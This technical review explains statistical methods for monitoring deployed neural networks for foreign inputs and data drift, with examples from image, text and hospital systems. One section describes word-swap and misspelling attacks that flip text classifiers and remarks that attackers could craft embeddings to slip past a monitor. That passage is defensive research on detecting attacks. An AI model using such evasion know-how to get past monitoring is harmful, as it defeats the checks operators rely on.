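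A one-class boundary encloses the reference points as tightly as possible, and the monitor raises an alarm for anything outside. The best-known method, support vector data description (SVDD), looks for a sphere with centre a and radius R. It minimises

R² + C · Σ_i ξ_i,  subject to ‖x_i − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

Here ξ_i measures how far the reference point x_i lies outside the sphere, and C sets the penalty for leaving points outside. Few classes form a sphere, so analysts often replace the distances with a kernel function, which allows boundaries of other shapes. With a bell-shaped kernel, a new point falls outside the boundary when a weighted sum of bumps is too low at that point, so the result resembles a density estimate.

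Like density scores, neighbour distances can detect a point in the gap between two clumps. But with these methods the analyst has to choose k, C or the width of the bumps, usually without any foreign inputs to test the choice on. Rescaling one neuron can also change which points are neighbours. The four depths in their standard forms have no such settings and don't depend on the neurons' scales, although for their approximate versions the analyst has to choose the number of search directions. Having fewer settings doesn't mean that depth detects more foreign inputs.

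### The alternatives on CIFAR-10

Malinovskaya and colleagues put three of these scores into r charts for their image classifier, with the same embeddings and reference images as the depth charts and α = 0.05. The first figure in each pair is the signal rate on ordinary images and the second is the detection rate on foreign ones:

| Score | 2,000 reference images | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
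| Isolation forest | 53% / 93% | 46% / 89% | 38% / 83% |
| Local outlier factor | 56% / 93% | 48% / 87% | 39% / 77% |
| Kernel density score | 7% / 5% | 7% / 7% | 7% / 10% |

The paper concludes that projection depth outperforms all the others. With 4,000 reference images, it raised alarms on 31% of ordinary images and detected 79% of foreign ones. The isolation forest detected more foreign images but also raised more alarms on ordinary ones. Its rates were almost the same as those of robust halfspace depth (37% and 83%).

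It is fairer to compare the methods at similar alarm rates. Projection depth with 3,000 reference images raised an alarm on 39% of ordinary images and detected 86% of foreign ones. At the same alarm rate, the local outlier factor detected 77%. The isolation forest detected 83% at an alarm rate of 38%, so it was only two or three points behind projection depth, and that gap could easily disappear after retraining. The local outlier factor's nine-point gap is probably real for this network, but another choice of k might narrow it.

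The kernel density score came closest to the intended alarm rate of 5% on ordinary images, but it detected few foreign ones. With 2,000 reference images, it did no better than random alarms. In the simulated test, where embeddings had three values, the same score had detected all 50 foreign points with no alarms on the 50 normal ones. The number of dimensions is a likely reason for the difference, because a few thousand kernels leave most of a 16-dimensional space uncovered, and the estimated density there is of little use for monitoring. The result applies to one version of the score with one set of settings, so it doesn't rule out density estimates in general.

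In the simulated test, the local outlier factor also detected every foreign point and signalled on 4% of normal ones. The isolation forest detected every foreign point too, but signalled on 12% of normal ones (6 of 50). If its true false alarm rate were 5%, six or more false alarms in 50 would occur about one time in 26.

### One-class boundaries around embeddings

Maboudou-Tchao, Senaratne and colleagues, in *Embedded One-Class Classification for Deep Neural Network Representations* (2026), compare one-class boundaries with depth and several other approaches. They train a network for its ordinary task, classification or regression, fix its weights, and fit a boundary to the embeddings from a chosen hidden layer. They use either SVDD or its least-squares version, which replaces the inequality in the formula above with an equation and penalises the squares of the ξ_i. Fitting the least-squares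 version only requires solving a system of linear equations, but every reference point influences the result, including those well inside the boundary.

The simulations changed the mean of the data, its covariance, or both. A change in covariance can alter the spread or orientation of the data without moving its centre, so it tests a monitor differently from a shift in the mean. Further experiments varied the hidden layer and the activation function. The competing methods were based on depth, density, covariance, isolation, or networks trained specially for one-class detection.

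The one-class boundaries were competitive, and often missed few out-of-control inputs while accepting the intended share of in-control ones. But no method was best in every setting. This fits the image results above, where the isolation forest and the depth charts performed similarly. It also makes sense because whether an ellipse or a more flexible boundary works better depends on the cloud of embeddings.

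Maboudou-Tchao and colleagues also altered the network itself, once by perturbing its weights directly and once by changing its training conditions. *One-Class Classification in Neural Networks*, a 2025 conference abstract by Maboudou and Senaratne, had already given shifting network parameters as a reason to monitor embeddings. A deployed network's weights are normally fixed, but a faulty update could change them. Suppose an embedding value is x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs average 2 and 3, so the value averages 5. If the second weight changes from 1 to 1.2, the average rises to 5.6 even though the inputs haven't changed. A monitor that still uses the old reference sample can detect this shift, but it can't tell a changed network from changed inputs. The operator can check whether the network changed by rerunning stored inputs, because an unchanged network gives them the same embeddings as before.

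A change in the output layer's weights is harder to detect because it doesn't change the embeddings. An r chart could still detect it if the network now classified cats as dogs, since the chart would compare the cats' embeddings with those of dogs. A single boundary around all the classes would not detect this change.

Three example applications of the method use internet firewall records, an electricity market dataset called ELEC2 and an artificial data stream called SINE1. In the usual version of SINE1, the two labels swap at a set time while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. As in the newsletter example, detecting the swap requires labels or a network retrained on the new data.

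Other researchers train a network specifically to learn the boundary around normal inputs. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) describes Deep SVDD, which adjusts a network's weights to bring its outputs for all normal inputs as close as possible to a fixed centre. The method uses a second set of training data to set the alarm threshold. The network has to be designed so that it can't send every input to the centre, which would minimise the distance but detect nothing. Monitoring a deployed classifier this way requires running a second network. That network can detect foreign inputs that the classifier's own embeddings don't distinguish from normal ones, but it can't show how the classifier represents them.

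In the doctoral dissertation *Robust Deep Learning One-Class Classification*, Alnofaie (2026) says that contaminated reference data are a problem for both versions of the sphere and proposes a loss with an upper bound. Under a squared loss, a reference point with a deviation of 10 counts 100 times as much as one with a deviation of 1, so a few stray points can pull the boundary towards them. A bounded loss limits their influence. In simulations and real applications, the robust version missed fewer anomalies, particularly when the data were noisy or contaminated.

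*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also builds on SVDD, but uses paths that take one neuron from each layer instead of a single layer's embedding.

### Foreign text and averages over random directions

Malinovskaya and colleagues experimented with embeddings of at most 16 values. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, produce much longer embeddings. The standard size of BERT, an early transformer that researchers often adapt for classification, has 768 values per layer, which is too many for halfspace depth to be practical.

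Colombo and colleagues use a depth that takes the average instead, called integrated rank-weighted depth. For each of many random directions u, it finds the share of reference points on either side of the new point and keeps the smaller one:

D(z) = average over u of min{F_u(⟨u, z⟩), 1 − F_u(⟨u, z⟩)},

where F_u(t) is the share of reference points whose position along u is at most t. In the earlier cloud of five points, (3, 0) has a halfspace depth of 0, but along steep directions the point (0, 2) or (0, −2) lies beyond it. Averaging over all directions gives (3, 0) a depth of 0.075, (4, 0) a depth of 0.059 and (300, 0) a depth of 0.0008. The average can thus rank points outside the convex hull.

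This depth treats all directions equally, so it can misrank points when a cloud is long and thin. For example, in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, the point (15, 0) is ordinary, at 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, while (0, 5) is very unusual, at 5. Mahalanobis depth ranks them correctly, at 0.31 and 0.04. The averaged depth reverses the order, at about 0.09 and 0.27, because (0, 5) looks unusual only along directions close to the vertical. Rescaling the cloud to equal spread in every direction would solve this, but that requires the covariance matrix.

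To test the scores, Colombo and colleagues trained BERT and two related transformers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to classify film reviews, newsgroup posts or questions. The foreign texts came from other datasets. The table shows averages over 1,440 combinations of network, training data, foreign data, random seed and length of training. The first figure is AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing. The second is the share of ordinary texts that set off an alarm when the limit is set to detect 95% of the foreign ones.

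| Values scored | Mahalanobis distance | Averaged depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 93.8% / 19.8% | 92.6% / 37.8% |
| All layers, joined end to end | 90.4% / 28.9% | 96.1% / 19.1% |
| All layers, averaged | 81.2% / 40.2% | 97.0% / 15.4% |

The averaged depth gave the best overall result, but only when it used every layer. On the last layer alone, Mahalanobis distance did better, with about half as many false alarms. These results therefore support using the averaged depth to monitor several layers, but not replacing Mahalanobis distance on a single late layer. Both the averaged depth on all layers and Mahalanobis distance on the last layer did better than the highest softmax score, which had an AUROC of 89.7% and 45.5% false alarms.

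Colombo and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis distance performed worse on the averaged layers because those values are further from a normal distribution. That may be part of the reason, but the distance can rank points well without normality if they form a roughly elliptical cloud. The shape of the cloud or a poorly estimated covariance matrix therefore probably matters more than normality.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the training data. For film reviews from the SST2 dataset, the averaged depth with all layers had an AUROC of 93.8%, compared with 86.3% for Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. For questions from TREC, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC, at 99.0% compared with 97.6%. The depth charts had also failed on questions from TREC, but in that test the foreign inputs were other questions from the same collection. Here they were texts such as film reviews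 and image captions, which look nothing like short factual questions. The classifiers here were also much more accurate, at about 97% compared with 81% in the earlier test.

Longer training usually made detection worse. The classifiers had converged after about 3,000 steps and showed no overfitting by 20,000, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The exception was Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, which beat the averaged depth after more than 10,000 steps.

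### Adversarial text and halfspace-mass depth

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a classifier fail. In text, the attacker might misspell a word in a film review or replace it with a synonym, changing the classifier's answer from "positive" to "negative" without changing how a reader understands the review.

In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) tried to detect adversarial texts with halfspace-mass depth. Each of 10,000 random cuts divides the space in two, and the depth of a new embedding is the average share of reference points on its side of the cut. A point far from the center usually falls on the side with fewer reference points, so its depth is low. To save time, they placed each cut using a random subsample of 32 reference points.

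Halfspace-mass depth only counts points on either side of a cut, so it does not require estimating and inverting a large covariance matrix, which is difficult for embeddings of 768 values as well as for raw images. But like the averaged depth above, it can give wrong scores to points beside a long, thin cloud.

The test used nine published attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on two collections of film reviews and one of news articles. Each figure below is an average of 270 measurements. The first in each pair is AUROC, and the second is the share of unaltered texts that set off an alarm when the monitor detects 90% of the attacks. "Raw outputs" are the values for each class before the softmax function.

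| Values scored | Mahalanobis distance | Halfspace-mass depth |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last hidden layer | 88.8% / 49.7% | 92.0% / 32.1% |
| BERT, raw outputs | 90.1% / 32.3% | 91.9% / 35.8% |
| RoBERTa, last hidden layer | 89.9% / 44.1% | 93.4% / 29.0% |
| RoBERTa, raw outputs | 90.0% / 31.9% | 92.8% / 32.1% |

Halfspace-mass depth was clearly better than Mahalanobis distance on the last hidden layer, but much of its advantage disappears when each score uses the values that suit it best. For BERT, the false-alarm rates are then 32.1% and 32.3%, though the depth still leads by about two points in AUROC. Mahalanobis distance may do better on the raw outputs because these classifiers have only two or four of them, which makes the covariance matrix easy to estimate. On the foreign texts of the 2022 study, however, switching to raw outputs lowered its AUROC from 93.8% to 71.7%. An attack has to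 change the raw outputs to succeed, but a foreign text can leave them looking ordinary.

A false-alarm rate of 29% is far too high for most uses. If 1% of texts were attacks, only about 3% of the alarms would be for attacks. Individual results also differed widely from the averages. On the SST2 reviews, the false-alarm rate ranged from under 10% for one attack to over 70% for another. For two attacks on IMDB reviews, choosing different unaltered texts for the test changed the rate by more than 30 percentage points. Attacks that replaced words were harder to detect than those that altered characters.

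Colombo and colleagues argue that halfspace-mass depth also offers some security because it changes in steps, so attackers have no gradient to follow. But the nine attacks targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who knows about the monitor can also try to produce an embedding that looks ordinary.

### Unusual embeddings and wrong answers

An operator may want to substitute alarms for the missing error rate. Rainey and colleagues tested this with nearest-neighbour distances on radar images of ten kinds of vehicle. They trained 50 networks of the same design, each from different random starting weights, on simulated images with heavy random noise. Each embedding had 256 values. They set the limit at α = 0.01 and examined four of the networks in detail. The table gives the range over those four, using the distance to the single nearest neighbour.

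| Images | Flagged as unusual | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of objects, or pure noise | 100% | no correct class |

The monitor flagged far more of the noise-free simulated images than of the real images from a similar angle, but the networks classified the simulated ones more accurately. Many of the noise-free images were the training images before noise was added. On the 114 images from a steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images (96%) was also the most accurate (81%). Across all 50 networks, the correlation between accuracy and the share of unflagged images was statistically significant for only one of the four radar datasets. Rainey and colleagues conclude that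 such a detector can't serve as a proxy for accuracy.

The flags did contain some information about individual errors. Among real images from a similar angle, all four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones. For example, the best network classified 92% of the unflagged images correctly and 78% of the flagged ones. An operator could therefore use the flags to decide which of these images to check first. But this pattern doesn't hold for every kind of change. On the noise-free simulated images, one network was more accurate on flagged images (92%) than on unflagged ones (83%).

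The four networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet the share of noise-free images they flagged ranged from 48% to 92%. Krumpl and colleagues also found that a detector's success depends heavily on the network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) likewise compares detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, across representations and ways of training. An analyst choosing between depth, an isolation forest and neighbour distances should therefore test them on the network that will be in use, and again after retraining it.

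## Detecting a gradual or partial change in a stream

An operator can use a chart to decide whether a particular input is foreign or whether the stream as a whole has changed. With the recommended depth and 4,000 reference images, the CIFAR-10 chart signals on 31% of ordinary images and 79% of foreign ones. That makes it too noisy to judge individual images, but an operator can still use it to detect a change in the stream, because a lasting rise in the signal rate above 31% is evidence of a change.

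### How many inputs reveal a small change

Suppose 5% of the inputs become foreign. The alarm rate rises from 0.31 to

0.95 × 0.31 + 0.05 × 0.79 = 0.334.

To test for this rise, the operator counts the alarms among n inputs. The number of inputs needed is approximately

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the alarm rates before and after the change, α is the accepted risk of a false alarm and β the accepted risk of missing the change. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282, so

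n = [(1.645 × 0.462 + 1.282 × 0.472) / 0.024]² ≈ 3,200.

A service that receives 10,000 images a day collects the roughly 3,000 needed in about eight hours, and a hospital that receives 100 a day collects them in about a month. The test needs about 80,000 inputs if only 1% of them become foreign, and about 210 if 20% do.

False alarms on single images matter little when the goal is to detect a change in the stream. With a random reference sample, the chart signalled on 18% of ordinary images and 59% of foreign ones, and it would need about 3,100 inputs to detect the change. A chart calibrated to signal on 5% of ordinary images might detect about 23% of foreign ones, by the earlier extrapolation, and would need about 5,400 inputs. The strictest of these limits is therefore the slowest to detect a change.

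The calculation assumes that the operator knows the 31% exactly. Malinovskaya and colleagues measured it on 10,000 test images, so it has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Allowing for that error raises the number of inputs needed from 3,200 to about 4,750. If the baseline came from only 1,000 images, no number of new inputs would give 90% power.

### Why averaging magnifies a bias

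The Q chart, which averages the ranks in a batch, signalled on every foreign batch of five images but also on 71–76% of ordinary ones. If the ranks of ordinary inputs are too low, larger batches make false alarms more frequent. Suppose these ranks average 0.35 instead of 0.5, with the usual standard deviation of 0.29. For a single input, the gap of 0.15 is about half a standard deviation. The average of 25 ranks has a standard deviation of only 0.058, so the same gap is 2.6 standard deviations. With the normal approximation for the limit and α = 0.05, the chart would signal on 31% of ordinary batches of five, 83% of batches of 25 and nearly all batches of 100. The operator can avoid this by setting the limit from batches of held-out ordinary inputs, whose ranks have the same bias.

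The perfect detection rate also doesn't show that the method can detect a partial change, because the foreign batches contained only foreign images. In a stream with 5% foreign inputs, 77% of batches of five contain none, 20% contain one, and only about one batch in 3.2 million is entirely foreign. Even if every batch with at least one foreign image set off an alarm, the alarm rate would rise only from 71% to 78%.

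Malinovskaya and colleagues expect the Q chart to outperform the r chart if another procedure can filter out the Q chart's false alarms. That may be true for a sudden, complete change, but they did not test a partial one.

### CUSUM step by step

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart has no fixed batch size, which helps because nobody knows in advance when a change will begin. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, use two sums, one for rises and one for falls:

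S⁺_i = max(0, S⁺_{i−1} + x_i − μ₀ − k)

S⁻_i = max(0, S⁻_{i−1} − x_i + μ₀ − k)

Here x_i is the newest measurement and μ₀ is its in-control mean. The allowance k makes the sums drift back towards zero while nothing has changed. The chart signals when either sum exceeds a threshold h. Often k is set to half a standard deviation of x, and h to four standard deviations.

Suppose a service checks 1,000 images a day with the r chart above. The daily number of alarms averages 310, with a standard deviation of 14.6. To detect a rise to 334, the operator sets k to 12, half the rise, and h to 58. Each day adds the number of alarms minus 322 to the upper sum:

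| Day after the change | Alarms | Added to the sum | S⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 341 | 19 | 27 |
| 3 | 325 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 338 | 16 | 46 |
| 5 | 336 | 14 | 60 |

The chart signals on the fifth day. A 3-sigma chart of the daily counts would not signal on any of these days, because its upper limit is 354.

By a standard approximation for normally distributed counts, this CUSUM takes about 5.5 days on average to detect the rise and gives a false alarm about once in ten years. The 3-sigma chart would take about 11 days and give a false alarm above its upper limit about once in two years.

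The reset at zero is the main advantage over the S chart, which can move far from its limit before a late change begins. A slow change still takes time to show. If the foreign share grows by 0.1 percentage points a day, the expected count doesn't reach 322 until day 25, so the sum has no upward trend before then. With a smaller k, the chart reacts earlier but needs a higher h to keep false alarms rare.

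### The FDA-led study of medical images

Five of this work's seven authors are at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lists both foreign inputs and data drift among its research projects on medical devices. The journal version is Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*.

The first features tried were simple image statistics (mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis) and measures of texture. On 3-sigma charts, these could not adequately separate chest X-rays from other medical images. This supports using learned features, although the test didn't cover every possible monitor of raw images.

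They then compared features from an autoencoder with features from networks trained on labels. For each image, they computed either the Mahalanobis distance or the cosine similarity between its features and the average training features. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. The chart signalled when a single image's score was more than three standard deviations from the training mean.

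With label-trained features and cosine similarity, the results were as follows:

| Ordinary images | Foreign images | Foreign images detected | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal CT slices | Vertical CT slices | 98% | 12–15% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of scan | 98% | 1% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85% | 15% |
| Chest X-rays from one source | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85% | 17% |

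The preprint and the journal version report different figures for CT, and the range covers both. The label-trained CT features had an unusual advantage because the networks were trained on labelled examples of the foreign slices. Autoencoder features with cosine similarity detected only 1.4% of those slices. The X-ray networks were trained only to tell healthy from abnormal chests, so their setup is closer to monitoring a classifier's own embeddings.

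To test drift detection, Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day and charted each day's average score. For the first month, 0–1% of the images were foreign. In the CT stream, the share then rose to 3–5%, and CUSUM signalled within two days. In the journal version, the 3-sigma chart of daily averages first signalled on day 34, but the averages for most later days were back within its limits.

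When the share of other scans in the X-ray stream rose to 2–4%, CUSUM signalled on the first day of the change according to the journal version, and a day later according to the preprint's text. It also quickly detected a rise in the share of children's X-rays to 3–5%, but it had raised false alarms before the change. In the preprint, raising k from 0.10 to 0.50 for CT lengthened the detection delay from two days to four, with no false alarms at either setting.

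Counting alarms would take nearly 13 days instead of two. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 0.5% to 4% foreign would take about 1,260 images if about 13.5% of ordinary slices and 98% of foreign ones are flagged. Averaging the scores is faster because very unusual images count for more. An image 20 standard deviations below the mean lowers the average of 100 images by 0.2 standard deviations, twice the normal variation of that average. Averaging ranks would limit this effect, since a rank can't fall below zero and even the most extreme image is only 1.7 standard deviations below the average rank. However, when scores are averaged, a single corrupted image can set off an alarm.

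These streams were in some ways easier than real ones, because the foreign share jumped overnight and the simulation did not reproduce the order in which a hospital receives its images. Zamzmi and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and plan to test it on dated clinical data.

### A chart that learns what to look for

A depth or distance responds similarly to changes in many directions, so it is not especially sensitive to any one of them. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that learns the direction of a change while it runs.

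Before each input x_t arrives, the monitor uses past inputs to choose a function f_t that should give high values after the suspected change. It subtracts the function's average over a calibration sample from f_t(x_t) to get a return r_t, and updates

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ_t r_t), starting from M₀ = 0,

where λ_t is the size of the bet. An alarm follows when M reaches 1/α. With returns of exactly zero, M grows by 1 per input, so it reaches 200 after 200 inputs. If every return is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, M also grows by a factor of 1.2 each time and passes 200 after 20 inputs.

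The average run length between false alarms is at least 1/α in the limit of a large calibration sample. In experiments, 30 calibration inputs were enough for effective control. On three real text and image datasets, including data from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. The theory requires independent inputs, and the monitor must not use the calibration sample to choose f_t.

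### Monitoring in hospitals

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran a monitoring platform on stored chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. They took embeddings from a separate image model, reduced them to 27 principal components, and computed Hotelling's T². At one trust, T² exceeded the limit for 78 of 898 images. They attribute 90% of the outliers to real quality issues, mostly poor patient positioning.

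The control limit came from the same images it was applied to and lay slightly above the 90th percentile of their T² values, so a little under 10% of the images would exceed it in almost any collection. The number of flagged images is therefore not evidence of a change. Judging how well the chart finds poor images would also require knowing how common the same problems were among the unflagged images.

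The platform also ran CUSUM charts on the outputs of two commercial products, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The charts raised alarms for three kinds of finding from one product and one from the other. Each chart had a false-alarm probability of about 5%, so some of these alarms could be due to chance. Some of the authors work for the platform's maker.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mayo Clinic's routine monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The clinic charts usage, scan settings and patient demographics instead of embeddings. One brain-imaging algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero because somebody had changed a scan's description and the images no longer reached the algorithm. An embedding chart can't detect this failure, because there are no new embeddings to plot.

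Simple input charts can also detect real shifts. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services in Israel that predicts hospital admissions from 48 variables. In mid-2023, its monitor detected a shift in the values of one blood test. The test mattered little to the predictions, so the alarm revealed a change in the input but not a drop in accuracy.

### Correlated inputs and a changing mix of classes

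If alarms within a group of m inputs have correlation ρ, the number of inputs needed grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For CT scans of 50 slices each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 25.5, so matching the 3,200 independent inputs takes about 82,500 slices from 1,650 scans. A day's 100 slices might come from only two patients, and the average of those slices would then vary about five times as much as the average of 100 independent slices. Zamzmi and colleagues had no patient-level data to account for this correlation, though they consider the risk small for a check of slice orientation.

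An operator can reduce the problem by charting one value per scan. The limits should come from the variation between whole ordinary days, including weekends, so they allow for the remaining correlation.

A change in the mix of classes can look like the arrival of foreign inputs. Suppose a chart signals on 20% of ordinary cats and 42% of ordinary dogs. If the two are equally common, the overall alarm rate is 31%. If dogs rise to 61% of the stream, the alarm rate rises to 33.4%, the same as with 5% foreign inputs. Comparing each predicted class's alarm rate with that class's baseline largely avoids this confusion.

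Separate rates also make some partial changes easier to find. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, lists checking individual subgroups as a way to find problems that overall averages hide. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and assigns all the foreign inputs, which make up 5% of the stream, to one of them. The alarm rate in that class rises from 31% to 48%. The operator would then need about 840 inputs from the whole stream instead of 3,200, even with a limit ten times stricter to allow for testing ten classes.

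### When to update the reference sample

A fixed reference sample goes out of date, so after a harmless change, such as a new camera, the chart may keep signalling indefinitely. A reference sample that is always updated with the latest inputs can miss a gradual change. For example, if dirt on a lens moves the embeddings by 0.01 standard deviations a day, new inputs never differ from those of the last 30 days by more than about 0.15 standard deviations on average, although the total shift after a year is 3.65 standard deviations.

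Adding only inputs that did not set off an alarm doesn't solve this, because it also excludes ordinary outliers. If the depth ranking stays the same and α is 0.05, the first replacement raises the alarm rate on ordinary inputs from 5% to almost 10%. After five replacements it is 26%. Some foreign inputs still get in because they never set off an alarm.

It is safer to check a random sample of recent inputs by hand, replace the reference sample on a recorded date, and keep the old one for comparison. Cook and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic may update their limits for scan settings and demographics once an algorithm has performed adequately under the new conditions. Zamzmi and colleagues write that their charts adjust thresholds as the data evolve, but their method computes the limits from training data, so someone still has to decide when to recompute them.

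Retraining the network always requires a new reference sample.

### What to do after an alarm

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) advises hospitals to find the cause of an alarm before deciding on a correction. The chart doesn't identify the cause. When CUSUM signalled on children's X-rays, for example, the cause could have been the patients' age, the hospital or the way the images were taken.

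Checking the software and data supply first takes little effort. At the Mayo Clinic, an algorithm that outlines arteries often failed on images from new CT scanners. The cause was large images and thin slices rather than the scanners. Cook and colleagues excluded such images while the team developed a new model, so staff did not have to wait over an hour for runs that would fail.

If the technical checks find nothing, the operator can inspect the inputs with the lowest ranks to see what is new. The operator also needs labels for a random sample to find out whether accuracy has fallen. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% with 90% power at the one-sided 5% level takes about 360 labels. While the operator collects them, people can review the most unusual inputs.

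The correction depends on what the labels show. If accuracy is unchanged, the chart may need only a new reference sample. If the classifier still ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, recalibration can correct them without retraining. If new classes have appeared, the system needs a way to reject them or a network trained to recognise them.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on 1.35 million loans. The rule does nothing after a small shift in the inputs and recalibrates the model after a moderate one if its probabilities have become unreliable. After a severe shift, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if its measured performance is poor. Compared with retraining every year, the selected policy cut the cost by about 73%, with a modest loss in the model's ability to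 rank borrowers by risk.

That saving depends on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. They also chose the policy from 23 alternatives on the same nine years of data, so it might do worse in future years.

Other systems automate more of the decision. *Robust by Design* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) uses image features and the model's uncertainty to decide when to retrain a classifier of kidney images. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) compares recent embeddings with a reference window, estimates what kind of change has occurred, and then chooses a response. Such systems would still need labels to respond to a change in what the labels mean.

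Any investigation also depends on stored records. The FAMOS platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and Luis and colleagues lost the second trust's input and output data because they tried to extract it too late. An operator should keep the inputs where privacy rules allow, along with their embeddings, predictions and the network version, for at least as long as labels take to arrive.
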